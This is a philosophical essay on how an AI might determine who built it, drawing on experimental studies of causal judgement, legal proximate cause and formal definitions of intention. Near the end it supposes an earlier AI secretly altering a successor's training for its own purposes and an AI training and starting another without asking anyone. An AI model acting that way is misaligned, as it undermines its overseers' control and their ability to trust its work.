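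The problem would not have arisen if either the professor or the assistant had left the pens alone. Yet when the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser asked students how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that each person had caused it, the average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) attribute this difference to people mostly considering alternatives in which something normal replaces something abnormal. People can easily imagine the professor obeying the rule, but few think of the assistant giving up a pen she was allowed to take.

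The original experiment had only 18 participants. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) repeated it online with a larger group in *Two types of typicality*. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the average ratings were 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant, but 3.0 and 3.53 when the professor was allowed to take pens. The assistant's rating rose by about a point although she had done the same thing, which suggests that people judge causes partly by comparison.

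Two details make these results less striking. The scale's midpoint, 4, meant "neutral", so on average people did not really agree that the professor had caused the problem. They mostly denied that the assistant had. And according to Sytsma and colleagues, their second version did not mention who was allowed to take pens, and the two ratings did not differ significantly.

Blame does not seem to fully explain why people single out abnormal causes. Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people a story in which a patient recovers after a doctor and a pharmacist both approve a drug. The doctor's approval broke hospital policy, but the pharmacist's did not. Participants rated the doctor's decision as more of a cause of the recovery (3.9 versus 2.5), although nobody can be to blame for a recovery. They also rated a wire touching a battery it was not supposed to touch as more of a cause of a short circuit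 than a wire that belonged there (4.9 versus 2.7). The 327 philosophers in the sample showed the same pattern. This matters for AI because many people would regard a new system as an achievement rather than an accident.

It is less clear that people care about what is statistically normal. Sytsma and colleagues varied how often professors and assistants in general took pens, and found no effect on the ratings. They then varied how often these two individuals did so. People who took pens habitually got higher ratings than people who rarely did, the opposite of what we would expect if people preferred abnormal causes. Both findings held up in a final study with 760 participants. Based on further experiments, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose argue in *Following the FAD* that Halpern and Hitchcock's test does not match ordinary judgements, and that it would match them better if it used rules about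 what people may do instead of typicality.

### Models of how people select causes

More recent theories replace the ranking with numbers. In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) suppose that people imagine alternatives at random but think of normal ones more often. If the imagined alternative lacks the candidate cause, people check whether the effect disappears when everything else stays as it was. If it includes the candidate cause, they check whether the effect follows when everything else varies as it normally would. The strength of a cause is the share of these checks that it passes.

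Suppose an effect needs two events, whose probabilities of coming to mind are *p* and *q*. The strength of the first is then

(1 − *p*) + *pq*

The first term covers the alternatives in which the event doesn't happen, where the effect never occurs. The second covers the alternatives in which it does happen, where the effect occurs only if the other event happens too. A less normal event has a smaller *p* and so a greater strength. If the *other* event becomes less normal, *q* falls and the first event's strength falls too, as the assistant's did when the professor was breaking a rule. The formula also implies that breaking a rule raises a person's rating more if the other person broke one too, and a later experiment with 1,008 participants supported this.

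If either event alone would have been enough, the strength is *p*, so the *more* normal event should be the stronger cause. Icard and colleagues call this new prediction abnormal deflation and confirmed it in two studies. It is a problem for Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking. In the training-run model, either investor could have paid for everything. The only kind of witness for either V1 or V2 is a world where neither investor pays. The ranking therefore ties the two even if V2 broke the law by investing, although people would apparently give V2 less credit.

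Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose instead that people imagine alternatives that are both likely and similar to what actually happened, and call something a cause if it is strongly correlated with the effect across those alternatives. A fire is strongly correlated with a dropped match but hardly correlated with oxygen, because oxygen is present in nearly every alternative people imagine.

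### From a lit match to a suicide

Normality can also make a cause weaker along a chain. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a lit match on a ship that sets fire to a cask of rum. The fire destroys the ship, the insurer Lloyd's loses a great deal of money, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. Their model has one equation for each step:

- The rum ignites if someone lights a match and there is rum nearby.
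- The ship burns if the rum ignites and there is other flammable material nearby.
- Lloyd's loses money if the ship burns and Lloyd's had insured it.
- The executive kills himself if Lloyd's loses money and he was already mentally unstable.

The suicide depends on the match only if the other four conditions hold: the rum, the flammable material, the insurance and the executive's instability. Halpern and Hitchcock treat each of these as atypical, so any witness for the match has to include four atypical facts. A witness for the financial loss needs only the executive's instability. The loss is therefore a better cause of the suicide than the match, although the match still counts as a cause. A cause becomes weaker as the chain requires more abnormal conditions, but a long chain of ordinary steps need not weaken it.

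They present this as a well-known Irish case, *Regina v. Faulkner*, in which the executive's widow sued and lost. The real case seems to have been different. University of Minnesota Law Library's *Regina v. Cunningham*, a guide to a later case that relied on *Faulkner*, describes an 1877 appeal by Robert Faulkner, a sailor on the *Zemindar*. He had bored a hole in a cask to steal rum, lit a match while trying to plug the leak, and burned the ship. He was charged with the crime of maliciously setting fire to the ship, and the court had to decide whether his intention to steal was enough to convict him. It quashed the conviction, as the case note *Regina v Faulkner* also records. Neither account mentions an insurer's loss, a suicide or a widow, so the longer chain is best treated as a thought experiment. The court did reject the idea that Faulkner was responsible for everything that would not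 have happened without his theft.

Lewis gave a similar example. He writes a strong letter of recommendation for a job candidate, who gets the post. The runner-up takes a job elsewhere, which displaces a third candidate, who goes to another university, meets a spouse there and has a child. Eventually the child dies. Lewis accepted that his letter was a cause of the death, but called this *sensitive causation* because it depended on a complicated set of circumstances. If they had been slightly different, the death would not have happened or would not have depended on the letter. The philosopher James Woodward calls such causes unstable.

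An ancestor is an extremely sensitive cause of an AI. If any of forty couples had met a week later, the ancestor's child would probably have had no connection with the AI. The ancestor is still not a weak cause in Halpern and Hitchcock's sense, because people meeting, marrying and having children is normal at every step, so the chain of births adds hardly any abnormal conditions. The ancestor would count as a weaker cause only if the modeller added a variable for each chance meeting and treated each one as atypical.

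A test could use stability directly, without asking what is normal. It would rank the distant ancestors low, but it would also rank low a founder whose company nearly failed six times before it trained anything. The technician who started the final run would rank high because so little could go wrong afterwards. The only factory able to make the chips would also rank high, and oxygen would rank highest of all, because almost any way of building the AI would have depended on them.

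### What normality does to the training run

To apply Halpern and Hitchcock's test to the training-run model, we have to decide what was normal. Suppose that having children is normal and that the engineers' contracts require them to turn up for work. Ordering a run like this is unusual, and so is paying for one. An export ban forbids both suppliers from selling chips to the lab, but F1 sells them anyway.

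The model also needs a separate variable for L's choice to order the run. Without one, L's order follows automatically from the birth of A's child. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that the consequences of something typical are themselves typical, so the order would be as normal as the birth and L would drop out together with A. With the extra variable, the results are:

| Contributor | Normal behaviour | Cause under the revised test? |
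|---|---|---|
| A, the ancestor | Having a child, as A did | No |
| L, the lead researcher | Not ordering such a run | Yes |
| E1, E2, E3, the engineers | Turning up, as they did | No |
| V1, V2, the investors | Keeping their money | Yes |
| F1, the supplier | Obeying the ban | Yes |
| F2, the standby supplier | Obeying the ban, as it did | No |

This is the first test that keeps the lead researcher and excludes the ancestor because of what each of them did. Unfortunately, it also excludes the engineers for the same reason as the ancestor, treating reliable engineers as part of the background, like oxygen. The AI depends on E1 only if another engineer stays home, so any witness for E1 has two engineers breaking their contracts, which is less normal than what happened.

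F1, the supplier who broke the ban, is a cause and may be the best one. F1's witness keeps L's unusual order and removes the illegal sale, while L's witness keeps the sale and removes the order. If breaking the law is more abnormal than ordering an ambitious training run, F1's witness is more normal than L's, so F1 ranks above L. Without the ban, selling chips would have been F1's ordinary business, and F1 would not have counted as a cause.

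The normality test excludes only those ancestors who had children without violating a norm. Suppose a monk in the year 1000 broke his vow of celibacy and fathered a child from whom L descends. A world in which he kept his vow is more normal than the actual one, so the test counts him as a cause of the AI. The forty generations of ordinary births that followed do little to weaken his status as a cause. The AI's causal history must contain a great many people like him.

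Builders have a further problem if AI development becomes routine. In a lab that trains a new model every few months, the lead researcher normally orders the next run, so L becomes part of the background too. If the investors also pay as usual and nobody breaks any rules, nothing counts as a cause of the AI under the revised test. A referee of Halpern and Hitchcock's paper similarly worried that a typical event whose absence would be atypical could never count as a cause.

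The numerical models avoid that result, but under them the ancestor comes to count as much as the researcher once AI development is routine. In a simplified case, the AI needs only A's child and L's order. The child has a probability of 0.9, and the order has a probability of 0.1 while AI development is rare and 0.9 once it is routine. The figures below for Quillien and Lucas's model are plain correlations, which leave out people's preference for alternatives close to what happened.

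| | Ancestor | Lead researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, Icard and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Rare, Quillien and Lucas | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Routine, Icard and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Routine, Quillien and Lucas | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When such projects are rare, both models separate the researcher from the ancestor very well. Any cutoff between 0.2 and 0.9 would give the same answer, so the choice would hardly be arbitrary. Once the projects are as common as children, neither model separates them.

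Ordinary people might still say that a researcher created an AI even in a world full of researchers creating AIs. In the pen experiments, it made no difference how common the behaviour was in the group as a whole. But those experiments were about who caused a minor office problem, so the result may not carry over, and the committee experiments by Gerstenberg and colleagues found that people assigned more responsibility for unusual votes.

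### Whether selection is part of causation

Many philosophers would say that normality affects which causes are worth mentioning, not what the causes are. Critics call this view *egalitarian*. John Stuart Mill wrote in the nineteenth century that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them". Lewis said that he had nothing to say about the "principles of invidious discrimination" people use to single out one cause. Ned Hall holds that a complete list of a forest fire's causes has to include the oxygen and the dry wood.

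Hitchcock and Knobe agree with this about the equations of a causal model. But they ask why people would also have a concept of actual causation, since the equations are enough to work out what would happen under any change. They answer that the concept directs attention to the changes worth making. A student who failed a test would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, but it is more useful for her to notice that she would also have passed if she had drunk less the night before. Changing the abnormal factor is usually the better strategy because it is more likely to work next time and less likely to disrupt something else. In the pen story, making the professor follow the rule is better than stopping the assistant from taking pens.

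Even if this account correctly explains why people select causes, it gives an AI no reason to identify its builders the same way. On Hitchcock and Knobe's account, we single out the person whose behaviour we would most want to change, or to encourage if the result was good. Someone who wanted to prevent more AIs like this one might well start with the supplier who ignored the export ban, but that doesn't make the supplier one of the AI's builders.

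The experiments are compatible with both sides. Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism* describes two replies an egalitarian can make. The first is that selection is a bias. The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer accept Hitchcock and Knobe's account of the psychology, but compare selection to the mistakes people make about probabilities when some examples come to mind more easily than others. The second is that participants know both people caused the outcome, but avoid saying that the assistant caused it because that would misleadingly suggest she did something wrong.

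Some of the evidence favours the egalitarians. In an unpublished study by Wesley Buckwalter, a computer deletes emails because two people have logged on, one of them against the rules. When participants could answer "both", over 90 per cent did. In an experiment by Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann, two gardeners spray chemicals that are harmless separately but harmful together, and one of the chemicals is forbidden. People who read about the chemicals' effects gave a higher rating to the gardener who used the forbidden one. People who learned the effects from a series of slides did not rate the two gardeners significantly differently. An AI that worked out its origins from data might be more like the second group, in which case it would not single out any of its contributors.

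Other results suggest the opposite. Randolph Clarke and colleagues asked participants whether a driver who had broken no rules was one of the causes of a car crash, after telling some of them that the crash had many causes. Telling them this made no difference, and only 38 per cent of participants agreed even slightly that she was a cause. Knobe and Fraser asked separately what a witness would say and what the witness really believed. Breaking a rule affected both answers, though the sample was very small. Bebb and Beebee doubt that more psychological research will settle the matter, because people who agree on how causal selection works can still disagree about whether it is a mistake.

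### Who would supply the ordering

Halpern and Hitchcock leave open where the normality ordering comes from so that their framework can represent many kinds of judgement. But an AI using it to identify its builders would need someone to settle that question first.

Bebb and Beebee discuss a standard example in which scientists on Venus watch a forest fire on Earth through a telescope. Lightning is common on Venus and oxygen is rare, so the Venusians say that oxygen caused the fire. Similarly, an AI might single out different causes of its own existence than a human would, because training runs could seem ordinary and human childbirth unusual to a system that spends its time among other AIs.

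Giving the AI accurate statistics would not solve this, because how common something is depends on what we compare it with. Bebb and Beebee's example is a woman who eats lunch away from her desk on one day in ten, but always does so when she has accepted an invitation. Her absence is unusual if we count all days, but normal if we count only days with invitations. Similarly, an engineer's work on a large AI is very unusual for a human being but normal for an employee of the lab. The engineers therefore stay on the list if we compare them with all people, and drop off it if we compare them with their colleagues. As with the choice of variables, an AI could pick whichever comparison suited it.

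Livengood and colleagues recommend that the normality ordering contain only rules about what people may do. Rules seem more definite than statistics, but such an ordering could not rank an AI's makers if they all behaved properly. Rules also differ between countries, so moving the lab across a border could change who created the AI.

In a lecture abstract on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe argues that when people call something normal, they are judging both how frequent and how good it is. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which supporters and opponents of abortion reached different conclusions about what had caused the death of a fetus. An AI that thought its own creation was wrong might likewise attribute it more to the lead researcher than an AI that approved would. If the AI is supposed to learn its values from its builders, it can't use those values to identify the builders.

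## Closeness and intervening agents

An AI needs no values to work out which of its causes came last. The ancestor lived a thousand years ago and the engineers were at work last month, so perhaps the builders are simply the nearest causes. "Nearest" could refer to the time between a person's act and the AI's start, to the number of links in the chain between them, or to whether somebody else's free decision came in between. (It could also refer to how much information passed from the person to the AI, an idea that belongs with Kosoy's PreDCA protocol.)

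### Time and number of links

A time limit alone does not separate an AI's builders from its other contributors. If only people who acted in the month before the AI started can be its builders, someone who walked past the data centre on the last morning qualifies, and acted closer to the start than most of the staff. Requiring a but-for cause as well excludes most passers-by, but not one who smelled burning and alerted a guard in time to save the servers. The one-month limit also excludes the researcher who worked out the AI's design four years earlier and then retired. A five-year limit would include her, along with everyone who supplied an essential part or put out a fire in that time.

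It also isn't clear which event closeness in time should be measured to. Training can last for months, and afterwards the lab can copy the weights to new machines and restart the system every day. The person closest in time to a running copy may be whoever last restarted its server.

The law has sometimes used time limits, such as the old common-law rule that an attack counted as homicide only if the victim died within a year and a day. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosopher Michael Moore, gives two standard counterexamples to the idea that distance in space or time weakens a cause: a poisoner who sent candy from California to a victim on the other side of the United States, and a bomb that lies buried for years before it injures someone. The New York judge Benjamin Cardozo once replied that most people do think distance matters. Moore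 suggests that it may matter only as a rough guide to how many events come between a cause and its effect.

Counting those events gives different results depending on which variables the model includes. In the training-run model, the ancestor A affects the AI only through the lead researcher L, so A is two links away, while L, the engineers and the investors are each one link away. L's variable always equals A's, so we can remove it and let the AI depend on A directly, which puts A one link away too. We can also add variables for the engineers' draft, the reviewed code and the tested code, which puts the engineers four links away, farther than the ancestor. All of these models are accurate, and any physical process can be divided into smaller steps, so there is no true number of links.

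One way to fix the count is to include only people's decisions, not machinery or paperwork. A builder would then be someone whose act led to the AI without anyone else's decision in between. Courts already use a similar rule.

### Anne, Bob and the spilled petrol

The but-for test alone would make too many people liable for every accident, so English-speaking courts also require the defendant's act to be a *proximate cause* of the harm, meaning a cause that is close enough, in the relevant sense, to justify liability. The term goes back to the philosopher and lawyer Francis Bacon and still has no agreed definition.

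Suppose Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne's negligence as a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless, but not if he wanted to start a fire. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock remark that this reasoning often seems strange to philosophers. After all, there would have been no fire in either case without the spill. Their theory partly reproduces the law's verdict by ranking malice as less normal than negligence, but it still counts Anne as a cause when Bob is malicious, though a weaker one than Bob.

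The case illustrates a theory that the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré published in 1959. Moore sets it out in three steps:

1. A cause must at least be a necessary condition of its effect, or a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions, as in the NESS test.
2. Only two kinds of condition can be causes: free, informed and voluntary human acts, and abnormal coincidences of natural events. Everything else is background.
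3. If another event of either kind comes between a cause and the effect, the earlier one becomes background too.

Anne's spill therefore becomes a background condition if Bob acts maliciously, but not if he is careless, because then he doesn't know what he is throwing the cigarette into.

Courts are fairly strict about who can break a causal chain in this way. The person must act after the defendant, and for reasons the defendant did not supply. They must not have been forced to act by threats, necessity or a legal duty, and very young, insane or very drunk people don't count. Usually the person must also have intended harm or been reckless about it.

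### Whether the line is only policy

Lawyers disagree about whether rules like this describe anything real. The best-known argument that they don't comes from a case about an accident on a New York railway platform. Two guards were helping a man onto a moving train when his package fell on the rails. It contained fireworks, which exploded and knocked over some scales many feet away. The scales injured Mrs Palsgraf, who sued the railway.

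Cardozo (1928) rejected her claim in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company*, writing for the majority of the state's highest court. He reasoned that the guards had not wronged her, because nothing about the package suggested a danger to someone so far away, and that the law of causation was therefore irrelevant. Judge William Andrews dissented. He thought that the guards owed a duty of care to everyone, and that the case depended on whether their carelessness was the proximate cause of her injuries.

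But Andrews did not think that proximate causes differ deeply from other causes. He wrote that the law arbitrarily stops tracing events at some point, for reasons of convenience, policy and a rough sense of justice: "This is not logic. It is practical politics." His example was New York's rule on fires. If a railway negligently set fire to a man's haystack, and sparks from it burned his house and his neighbour's, he could recover damages from the railway but his neighbour could not. According to Moore, supporters of an early version of this rule defended it as a way to protect a growing railway industry from ruinous claims.

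If Andrews was right, the law has no principle that an AI could use to identify its creators. A court can weigh convenience and policy because it knows what its verdicts are for, but an AI that doesn't yet know who created it doesn't know whose interests to weigh.

Andrews suggested some questions for judges to ask, including whether the act was a substantial factor in the result, whether too many causes came in between, and whether a prudent person could have foreseen the harm. He thought foresight decided this case in Mrs Palsgraf's favour, although Cardozo had used much the same consideration against her. *Palsgraf Revisited*, a law review article, counts thirteen judges who ruled on the case at its various stages. Seven of them thought she should win or a jury should decide, but she lost because four of the other six sat on the highest court.

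Others have looked for a principle behind the line. One such principle follows Cardozo's idea that people should be liable only for harm from the danger that made their act wrong. In Moore's example, someone carelessly drops a can of nitroglycerin. It doesn't explode, but it cuts a man's toe and he bleeds to death. Dropping the can was careless because it might have exploded, so on this view the carelessness is not the legal cause of his death. Building an AI is not usually wrong, but we could ask instead whether the resulting AI is the kind a person expected to help make. This test excludes ancestors, much as degree of blame does, but it also excludes engineers whose system turned out to be something nobody expected.

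According to Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* (1992), Hart and Honoré argue instead that courts rely on distinctions people already make in ordinary causal judgements, so judges did not invent the line between Anne and the malicious Bob. Moore doubts that this would justify the law even if it were true, because responsibility should depend on what caused the harm and not on common opinion about it. His objection has less force here because "the people who built this AI" is an ordinary phrase, and the aim is to find whoever it ordinarily picks out.

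Moore takes more seriously the possibility that causation comes in degrees and fades. Julius Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for somebody to be reading an encyclopedia today, but so many other events have contributed that his causal responsibility has faded to nothing. Hart and Honoré's rule leaves out this fading, because it treats a causal chain as either broken or whole. Fading would exclude the ancestor, but if the number of other contributors is what weakens a cause, it also weakens each engineer in a lab of several thousand people. If the number of steps is what weakens it, the retired designer ranks below the person who pressed the key. Some judges have asked juries whether an act was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A vague line like that needn't be arbitrary if nearly everyone falls clearly on one side or the other, but without a way to measure the fading,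 an AI could not tell whether the designer does.

### What the intervening-act rule does to the training run

To apply Hart and Honoré's rule to an AI project, we have to relax the requirement that an intervening person behave badly. Nobody misbehaves in an ordinary training run, so the strict rule would not exclude the ancestor as a creator. We can instead suppose that any free and informed act breaks the causal chain.

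The rule then excludes A, because L's decision to order the run and the decisions of many parents came in between. Unlike a ten-year cutoff, the rule gives a reason for excluding A, and it makes no exception for a monk who broke his vows. It also excludes miners and chip makers, because the lab decided for itself what to do with the chips.

Suppose Ann starts the run after all the others have done their part. She performs the last free act, so on the simplest version of the rule she is the AI's only builder. The legal condition about motives makes this result less absurd. Ann pressed the key because L told her to, and someone who acts on a motive that L supplied does not break the causal chain from L to the AI.

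| Contributor | Any later free act breaks the chain | Only acts with an independent motive break it |
|---|---|---|
| A, the ancestor | Out | Out |
| The retired designer | Out | Out |
| F1, the supplier | Out | Out |
| V1, V2, the investors | Out | In, if they asked L for this AI |
| E1, E2, E3, the engineers | Out | Out |
| L, the lead researcher | Out | In |
| Ann | In | In |

The engineers still don't count as builders because they gave Ann no reason to start the run. It doesn't help to reply that Ann's contract obliged her to start it, so her act was not free and can't break the causal link between anyone else and the AI. The engineers' contracts would then make their work unfree too, and under the second step unfree acts can't be causes, so L would be the only builder left.

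If we treated L, Ann and the engineers as one agent, "the lab", the engineers would count as creators again. The answer would then depend on whether the lab also includes the retired designer, the contractors who label data or the investors with seats on the board.

The rule can also count the wrong people as creators. After Ann pressed the key, the staff of the local power station kept the electricity on through weeks of training. No free decision comes between their work and the finished AI, so they are closer to it than the engineers who wrote its code. A neighbour who chose not to burn down the data centre during those weeks would be just as close, though courts usually don't hold people liable for failing to prevent something.

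Suppose a lab finishes all the code for an AI but then cancels the project, and a thief steals the code and runs it. Most people would probably say that the lab built the AI and the thief switched it on, but by this rule the thief is the only builder. Anyone who wanted the AI's service could exploit the same weakness just by arranging to be the last person to act freely before the AI started.

The law has a similar gap and fills it without relying on causation. If somebody gives a killer a gun, the killer's free act comes between the gift and the death. Prosecutors can still charge the giver as an accomplice for knowingly helping with the crime. Moore says the distinction between principals and accomplices arguably depends largely on this view of causation. The engineers could likewise count as builders because they knowingly helped, but that depends on what they had in mind, not on how close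 they were.

### When earlier AI systems do the work

AI systems now do much of the work that immediately precedes a new AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI, Claude, writes more than 80 per cent of the code that enters the company's codebase. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In OpenAI's research teams, the ratio was 3.1 to 1 in mid-August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

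Hours and lines of code don't show who made the decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far Claude runs the company's AI research and development. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from general instructions while people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the share of work that Claude led at about 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent of the work and ran none of it entirely by itself. Claude also did the grading, which is a reason for some caution.

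*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, working without human help, agents at OpenAI completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Their estimated success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, which is about as close in time to a new AI's creation as work can get.

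People still make the largest decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The independent evaluator METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Globaia's summary of the results says that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. The public can check only some of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

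Earlier AI systems may therefore already be closer to a new AI than most of the people at the lab, whether closeness is measured by time or by number of links. Whether these systems break the causal chain depends on whether their acts count as free. Hart and Honoré held that only human acts could break the chain, but they had no reason to consider software that could write and test its own successor. The condition about motives is more useful. An agent that writes code because an engineer asked for it acts on the engineer's motive, as Ann acts on L's, so the agent does not break the chain between the engineer and the new AI.

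It is harder to say this of an AI that leads. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes "AI leads" as the stage where AI makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. We could answer that people supplied the AI's motives for those decisions too, by training it. But parents also shape their children's motives, and the rule excludes L's ancestors only because L's decisions count as L's own. Perhaps training shapes an AI much more precisely than upbringing shapes a child. That may be a good reason to treat the two differently, but it has nothing to do with closeness.

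Suppose one AI designs, trains and starts another without asking anyone. If the first AI counts as a free agent, it is the second one's nearest maker, and the instruction to serve its builders no longer directs the second AI to serve any human. This might do little harm if the first AI faithfully served people, because the second would then serve them indirectly. If the first AI counts as a tool, the causal chain runs back through it to the last person who acted freely. The second AI would have to choose between these readings to decide whom to serve.

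An earlier AI that does what the engineers asked does not come between them and the system it helps to train. In the worst case, though, it secretly alters the training for its own purposes. It is then in the position of the malicious Bob, and the engineers are in Anne's, so under the rule the saboteur would be the new AI's maker.

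## Intention to create, and the debate over who is a parent

The thief who ran the stolen code took the last free step towards the AI, but the engineers were the ones who had set out to make it. So perhaps an AI's builders are the people who meant to create it and succeeded. This rule excludes the ancestor, who never imagined an AI, and the neighbour, who would have left the data centre alone whatever was in it.

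### Intention in a causal model

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in terms of an agent's beliefs and utilities. Roughly, someone who does *a* intends an outcome if they would not have done *a* had it made no difference to that outcome. The full definition has three parts:

- An agent intends to do *a* if the agent had an alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility.
- An agent intends to affect the variables *O* by doing *a* if *O* belongs to a set *O*′ that explains the choice. This means that if *O*′ were going to take the values that *a* would give it anyway, some alternative would be at least as good as *a*. *O*′ must also be minimal, so that no smaller part of it explains the choice.
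- An agent intends the particular outcome *O* = *o* if the agent intends to affect *O*, thinks *o* possible, and expects no other possible value of *O* to be better.

Writing EU for expected utility, the condition on *O*′ is

EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a*′, *O*′ ← *o*′<sub>*a*</sub>)

where *o*′<sub>*a*</sub> is the value *O*′ would have if the agent did *a*, and the maximum is over the alternatives *a*′ in a chosen *reference set*.

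The minimality condition excludes side effects from what an agent intends. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis bombs a restaurant table to kill his cousin Rufus for an inheritance, knowing that Sibella will be sitting there too. Louis would have planted the bomb even if it could not affect Sibella, so he intends only Rufus's death. The third part of the definition excludes results the agent does not want. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death.

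### One engineer and one investor

Suppose that engineer E1 values her pay at 5, the AI's existence at 3 and the effort of going to work at −1, and that she believes the AI won't exist without her. Working is worth 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 to her, and staying at home is worth 0. If only her pay were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 5, and if only the AI were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 3. She would still go to work in both cases. If both were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 8 and she would stay. Since it takes both guarantees to keep her at home, she intends to create the AI as well as to earn money.

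Now suppose that the AI is worth only 0.5 to her. Working is then worth 4.5, and she would stay home if she were certain to be paid either way. She intends only to earn money, so under this test she is not a builder, even if she wrote half the code.

The verdict also depends on the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when he could have taken another that pays the same and pleases his parents. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, but compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. If we compare E1's work with an equally well-paid job at a bank, her pay no longer explains her choice. Even at a value of 0.5, the AI is now her whole reason for choosing the lab, so she becomes a builder. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using what the person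 would do by default, or what society expects, as the comparison, but accept that people may disagree about the right model.

For investor V1, the choice of variables matters as well. Suppose V1 pays 4, will receive 10 if the AI exists, has no other interest in it, and believes it will not exist without this money. Our first model has one variable for the AI and one for V1's profit, and V1 profits only if V1 has paid and the AI exists. If the profit were guaranteed whether or not V1 paid, V1 would keep the money, so V1 intends the profit. If only the AI were guaranteed, V1 would still have to pay to profit from it. The AI therefore doesn't explain the choice by itself, and counting it as intended along with the profit would violate minimality, so in this model V1 doesn't intend to create the AI.

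We can then add a variable for whether V1 owns shares, and let the profit depend on both the shares and the AI. V1 would keep the money if sure of having the shares and sure that the AI would exist, but not if sure of only one. The AI now belongs to a minimal set, so V1 does intend to create it, although nothing about V1 has changed. The same is true of an engineer whose only pay is a bonus for success. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner met this difficulty with a student who studies for good grades and the job they will bring. In their simplest model she does not intend to get the job, and they have to add a variable for her sense of accomplishment to change that result.

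The definition has a worse problem when the engineers know about each other. In the training-run model, any two of the three engineers are enough to create the AI. If E1 knows that the other two will turn up, the AI will exist whatever she does, so its existence can't help explain her choice. By this definition she doesn't intend to create it, even if she wants to. The same is true of her two colleagues.

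Uncertainty helps somewhat. If E1 thinks her work has a probability *p* of determining whether the AI is created, she intends to create it if she values it at more than 1/*p*. This threshold is 2.5 when *p* is 40 per cent, and no value is high enough when *p* is 0. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends the definition to models with several agents and assumes that they all know the structure of the game. Under that assumption, engineers who know they are replaceable would be common.

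Most people who care about a project probably want to *help* build it. We could reply that E1 does too, and that she can help only by going to work. But the test would then define builders as people who intend to help build the AI, which is circular.

### Mistaken beliefs and lucky accidents

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found that the 2018 definition can also pick out the wrong outcome as intended. In their example, an algorithm chooses videos to keep a user watching. It scores highest when the user falls asleep with the app running, which sometimes happens but which the algorithm can't influence. By the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the viewing that happens while the user sleeps, not the viewing its choices cause.

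Their replacement definition depends on what the agent would do if the outcome were certain only in particular circumstances. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in this sense, the agent's decision is an actual cause of it *in the agent's own model of the world*. That model may be wrong, so the blogger who wrongly believes that a post will persuade a lab to build an AI can satisfy the definition. A test for builders must therefore also check that the person really was part of a cause.

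This extra check excludes the blogger but not every distant enthusiast. Suppose thousands of people each give a lab ten pounds. A donor who wrongly believes that their gift will decide whether the AI gets built intends to create it, and may well be part of a cause of it. The test therefore counts that donor as a builder, but not an equally enthusiastic donor who gives the same amount knowing that it will make no difference.

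An AI would also have to find out what people wanted. Ward and colleagues suggest inferring this from behaviour. If people change what they do once an outcome is certain, they had been acting to bring it about. They tried this test on the language model GPT-4. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, the purpose of the first answer was to get an ambulance. But GPT-4 also translated instructions for making an explosive, and refused to do so when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

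A lab's history might contain similar evidence, such as who stopped working when a rival released an equivalent system, but probably not for every member of staff.

Even someone who wanted the AI and caused it may have done so by accident. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, the killing was unintended because Louis would have preferred not to run anyone over. For the same reason, a lead researcher who starts the run three days early by leaning on a keyboard has not intentionally created the AI.

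Their definition doesn't help if the accident happens later. Suppose the lead researcher orders the run on purpose, but a fault then deletes the team's design. The computers load somebody else's abandoned code instead, and by luck it produces exactly the AI the researcher wanted. The researcher intended this outcome and gave the order that caused it, but the AI wasn't built from the researcher's plan.

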